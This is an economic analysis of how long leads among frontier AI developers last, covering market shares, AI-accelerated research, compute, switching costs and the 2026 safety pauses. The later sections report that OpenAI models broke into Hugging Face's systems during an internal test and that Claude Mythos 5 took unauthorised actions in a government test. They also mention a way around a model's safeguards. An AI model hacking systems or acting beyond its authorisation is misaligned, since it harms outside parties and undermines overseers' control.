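Du estimates that the market for paid access to language models became much less concentrated as models improved. Its Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13 percent in 18 months.

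These figures are rough because Du had no data on how much customers bought and had to estimate market shares indirectly. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, but this relies on an old standard that counted a market as highly concentrated only above 2,500. American competition authorities lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023.

Raman and colleagues measured the use of models on OpenRouter by counting tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Use became less concentrated between January 2025 and August 2026, as the equivalent number of equal-sized developers grew 2.7-fold. Customers still mostly used models near the top, with those within 150 points of the LM Arena leader handling 70 percent of the tokens.

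Token counts give cheap and expensive models equal weight. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. Closed models took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The figures are about a year apart, so part of the difference may be a shift towards open-weight models, but price alone could explain much of it. If open-weight models handled 80 percent of tokens at $0.50 per million and closed models handled the rest at $10, closed models would still take 83 percent of the money. OpenRouter also probably attracts customers who like to compare models, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

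Prices suggest that a developer can earn a lot from a lead of a few months, and earn it again if its next model is also ahead. Du compared the prices of reasoning and non-reasoning models in each quarter. In the third quarter of 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1-preview, 83 times the price of non-reasoning models. DeepSeek then released R1 at $0.55, about half the price of non-reasoning models in the quarter it was released. But in the next quarter OpenAI charged $10 for o3, which was 23 times the price of non-reasoning models. Each comparison rests on very few models.

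### The models that developers hold back

Comparisons of public models leave out the ones that developers don't release publicly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. In September, Anthropic's researchers reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). According to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was significantly less capable at such work than the strongest closed American models.

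Z.ai therefore took about five months to match this ability, counting from Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic must have had the model for some time before that, so its lead was longer. OpenAI's record of its models' progress also includes an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If a developer uses a model for three months before releasing it, a rival that matches it four months after release is seven months behind. Followers can also hold models back, but a developer trying to win customers from the leader has less reason to.

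### The leader changes more often than the group

The lead can change often among a few developers without any outsider taking it. If three equally good developers each release a new model every quarter, first place could change every month without anyone else reaching it. A follower that is always four months behind also never takes the lead. Looking back on 2025, Interconnects counted only four substantial sellers of closed models. It described open-weight models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

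Developers also have strengths that outlast their time in first place. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's rating in each subject with what its overall rating would predict. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and subject, the rating was either above the prediction in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Anthropic, for example, was consistently weaker in English than its overall rating suggested. A customer who needs one skill may have good reason to stay with a developer that has lost first place.

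A newcomer can reach the front, as xAI did two years after its founding. Its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, just ahead of OpenAI's o3, which had scored 147.3 in April. Four weeks after Grok 4, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.

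## What could turn a lead of months into a lasting one?

A lead of a few months would last for years only if the leader's advantage grew faster than rivals could copy it. In the most discussed scenario, the best AI systems start doing the research that produces better ones.

### The same delay, a wider gap

Suppose better methods make the computing used for AI training six times as productive each year. A developer three months behind then needs 6^(1/4), or about 1.6, times as much computing as the leader to get the same result. If AI doubles the speed of research, each year brings two years' worth of progress, and productivity grows 36-fold. A developer three months behind then needs 36^(1/4), or about 2.4, times as much computing as the leader. The same three-month delay therefore leaves the follower's models further behind in quality.

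Even if AI speeds up research, the follower needn't fall further behind in time. Suppose the follower is three months behind, and research doubles in speed at any developer whose AI reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and works at double speed for three months before the follower gets there. The leader is then ahead by six months of progress at the old speed, up from three. But the follower now works twice as fast too, so it can cover that distance in three months. The delay would grow only if something, such as a shortage of chips, kept the follower from getting the same boost.

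A wider gap could still be worth a lot of money. In Fudenberg and Koh's formula, doubling the gap in capability squares the ratio of the leader's profit to the follower's. A leader that earned twice as much as its follower would then earn four times as much.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives an example that shows how much a short lead could grow. The example starts with AI that automates the engineering side of AI research and ends 18 months later with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A given amount of computing produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the start, so the first half of the progress between those points takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A laboratory on the same path but three months late would trail by only about 4 percent of the total progress early on, but would be only halfway when the leader finished.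 The 18 months and the tenfold increase are assumptions, but any path that speeds up this much turns a short delay into a large gap.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the most detailed figures. It reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's coding agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every day worked by its research staff. Each researcher was also running more experiments on average than at any time since counting began in January 2025, though researchers also had more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures suggest, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. People still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

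The pretraining record OpenAI published in November suggests that its results have also improved faster. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But the record doesn't show how much of this speedup came from AI and how much from more computing or people's ideas.

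METR also investigated Anthropic, with unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't check the bottleneck analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

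By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human work, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference could be due to chance. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above this trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing and investment.

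Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in late November that Gemini's development had sped up because AI was helping to improve itself. He may have had newer evidence, since Google had released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, that month. Google also has a commercial reason to talk about self-improvement. The Next Web reported that its strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, called self-improvement a key part of the case for investing in AI and admitted that AI revenue doesn't sustain the industry's capital spending. The October report is probably better evidence than the interview, although its conclusion relied partly on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

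If DeepMind's October finding is right, Google returned to the front without much research help from AI, so any speed-up from AI at Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet put them out of reach. Rivals can also buy many of the same tools, because the models that speed up research are mostly the ones that developers sell for writing software. The leader has a real advantage only in the months when it uses a better model than its rivals can buy.

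### Revenue that buys computing power

A leader with more customers can buy more chips, train better models and win still more customers. How fast this widens a lead depends on how much extra computing speeds up research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that a laboratory must quadruple its research computing to double its speed.

On that assumption, small differences in revenue have little effect on the pace of progress. At the revenue run rates of late November 2026, Anthropic would have 16 percent more research computing than OpenAI if both spent the same share of revenue on it. Anthropic would then progress about 8 percent faster and gain less than a month on OpenAI each year. A developer with ten times its rival's research computing would progress about three times as fast. Revenue is therefore more likely to separate the leading group from poorer developers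 than to decide who comes first within the group.

More customers can even slow research for a while, because serving them uses chips that research also needs. Demis Hassabis, who then led DeepMind, said in January 2026 that developers had to balance serving users with training (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Memory chips were scarce at the time, and he expected something else to run short next.

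Long contracts are valuable during shortages because a developer that reserves chips and electricity for years leaves less for everyone else. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion could have this effect. But such contracts also tie up the buyer's money, and companies with spare capacity rent it out, as SpaceX has done. Announced deals can also shrink. In August 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI's data-centre deal with Nvidia was $145 billion below the reported figure.

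For now, investors and older businesses pay for much of the computing, so a developer doesn't need the most AI customers to have the most chips. Alphabet planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026, up from an earlier $190 billion, while its models were behind. Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But investors' fears about the plan cut Alphabet's market value by half a trillion dollars in a single day, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. If investors lost patience with the whole industry, the developers with the most revenue of their own would gain a much bigger advantage.

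### Customers who find it hard to leave

Users can help a developer improve its models. Google, for example, trains on people's conversations with Gemini if they leave their chat history switched on. In principle, the most popular assistant should then improve faster than the rest, but so far this effect seems weak. OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and still lost its lead in quality that November.

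Customers also learn, and this may do more to keep them. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a company that builds a product on one developer's AI model. The more the company uses the model, the more cheaply it can adapt it. A second developer then offers an alternative. The first developer chooses its fee and how much technical information to publish. Publishing more encourages use now but also makes the rival's model easier to adopt.

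The developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns. If the customer learns little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the fee high but publishes less, to make leaving harder. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer cuts its fee so that the customer builds up enough experience to stay, and the developer can then publish more. The developer has more trouble keeping a customer that can apply its experience to the rival's model.

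Much experience with one AI model seems to transfer to others. Besanson (2026) points out in *The Inference Bottleneck* that companies increasingly use software that sends each task to whichever developer's model suits it. Products built around one model's particular features are harder to move, however. Kavukcuoglu said that people had been willing to switch platforms for Gemini 4 Neon once they saw that it worked better.

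Switching costs also protect a developer better when it falls behind only briefly. Suppose a rival's model would save a company $1 million a year, and moving to it would cost $500,000. If the company expects its current supplier to catch up in four months, moving would save it only about $333,000, so it stays. If it expects the gap to last a year, it moves. This may help explain why Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter of 2026, when its models had reportedly slipped relative to its rivals'. Switching costs can preserve a developer's lead in revenue while its models lag for a few months, but they don't improve its next model.

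### Owning several layers

Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres, trains its own models and puts them into products that billions of people already use. It doesn't pay another company's profit margin at each step, and it can test a new model in those products straight away.

Google has had most of these advantages for a decade, and they haven't kept it in the lead. It was behind in 2023, and in August 2026 SemiAnalysis no longer counted DeepMind among the frontier laboratories, according to Xataka. Two months later Google led on some tests. Owning the whole chain seems to have helped Google recover from setbacks more than avoid them.

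A developer that also sells applications could protect them by limiting competitors' access to its AI model. In Besanson's economic model, a supplier sells access to its AI model and competes with some of the companies that buy it. Giving those companies slower or more limited service wins customers for the supplier's own application, but the supplier loses fees if the companies leave. It has more reason to restrict service when its application's profit margin is higher, and less when access fees are higher or the other companies can switch suppliers more easily.

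Besanson judged in April 2026 that Google and OpenAI had the strongest incentives to do this. He thought the risk from Anthropic was high mainly in coding, where Claude Code competes with other companies' tools built on Claude. These rankings rest on rough judgements about each company and are not evidence that any of the three has mistreated a customer. Such discrimination would protect a developer's position in applications without improving its AI.

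### Keeping the best models private

A developer can slow its rivals by not releasing its best model. It can still use the model for its own research, but rivals can't buy, test or distil it. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Developers also share less of their research, which Hassabis blamed on commercial pressure.

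*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how much a follower might lose if it could no longer learn from the leader. In its model of two rival countries, the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning closes about a tenth of the gap each month. A follower six months behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. If the leader could keep everything secret, the follower would start at about a fifth of its former speed. Gan chose these numbers to fit a scenario, so the 81 percent is not a measurement. Limits on distillation would also block only one of the ways followers learn.

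A developer that keeps a model secret for long also gives up much of the income it would have earned before better models appeared. That income matters less if the developer expects the race to have a finishing line and thinks the model will help it get there first.

### Approval before release

As of early December 2026, the US Congress was considering several bills to regulate frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

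The cost of getting approval would burden small developers most. If it came to $100 million a year, it would equal about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its November run rate, but 10 percent of revenue for a developer with $1 billion in sales. Like any fixed cost, it would reduce the number of firms the market can support.

Requiring approval before release could help either the leader or its followers. If only the most capable models needed approval, the leader would have to wait while its followers kept releasing models. But if the leader could use its model internally in the meantime, its research wouldn't slow down, and followers would have to wait longer to distil the model. The delay could then lengthen the leader's real lead even as the public rankings became closer. This would be less likely if the rule also covered internal use.

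The government has already held back a leader once. *AI #173* reports that in June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after Amazon told it about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic doesn't seem to have suffered lasting damage. It outsold OpenAI for the first time that quarter and was back in first place on the main Artificial Analysis index by November.

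### Leaders that stop to fix a problem

In the summer of 2026, the leading developers slowed down. During an internal test, several of OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The dates and details in the table come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

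| Developer | When | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July and August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | After incidents reported in late July | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

Besides pausing training, the developers gave up computing and staff time. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and the company's new monitoring system used about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitored. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

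OpenAI and Anthropic worried about slowing down alone. Both endorsed a letter, signed by more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that asked the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied to such calls in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause."

### What a pause costs

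*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies this worry with an example in which each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If one of three evenly matched laboratories pauses for two weeks, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33.3 to about 32.5 percent. With a prize of $100 billion, that lowers its expected winnings by about $0.8 billion. A year's delay would cut its chance to about 17 percent and lower its expected winnings by roughly $16 billion.

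The paper also calculates how much safer another month would have to make the world before a laboratory would accept the delay. It measures safety by the cumulative hazard of catastrophe, where a hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1 percent chance. The required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. With three laboratories, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the answer is 0.0825. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of that. If the three could agree on a common pace, they would accept another month for a reduction of only 0.0025.

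One laboratory can't slow the race much by itself. If it almost stops its capability research, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. By the paper's equations, its own chance of winning the prize falls to about 1 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't change this, because it requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

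If one of the three laboratories left the race, the other two would cut their research from 50 to 11 percent of their computing, because each would have one rival to beat instead of two. Discouraging a trailing developer could therefore slow the remaining leaders, even without a common rule. The result is sensitive to the assumed danger and to how much the prize depends on speed, and no one has measured either.

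### Did rivals gain during the pauses?

Several rivals did well in the weeks around the pauses. Grok 4.6 reached the front in August, a version of Meta's Muse Spark came third on the Artificial Analysis index in September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October. Argon led Vals AI's index of professional tasks by about two points over Claude Opus 5.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*.

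The pauses probably explain little of this. Kavukcuoglu said in late November that much of Gemini 4's improvement came from decisions made six or seven months earlier, which was before the pauses began. Argon also trailed its rivals on some coding tests, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz called the model a substantial advance for Google but still preferred OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Grok had fallen back again by October.

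OpenAI also kept most of its chips busy. When it restricted work on Astra in early August, the computing it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. In the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Without the pause, it might have released Astra sooner or released a better model, but nobody outside the company can tell how much sooner or how much better.

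OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, far less than the four months by which open-weight models trailed the best closed ones. In Gan's model of two countries, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up even if the leader stops completely, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. A long pause would therefore be riskiest for a leader whose closest rival is equally well equipped. OpenAI and Anthropic have such a rival in Google.
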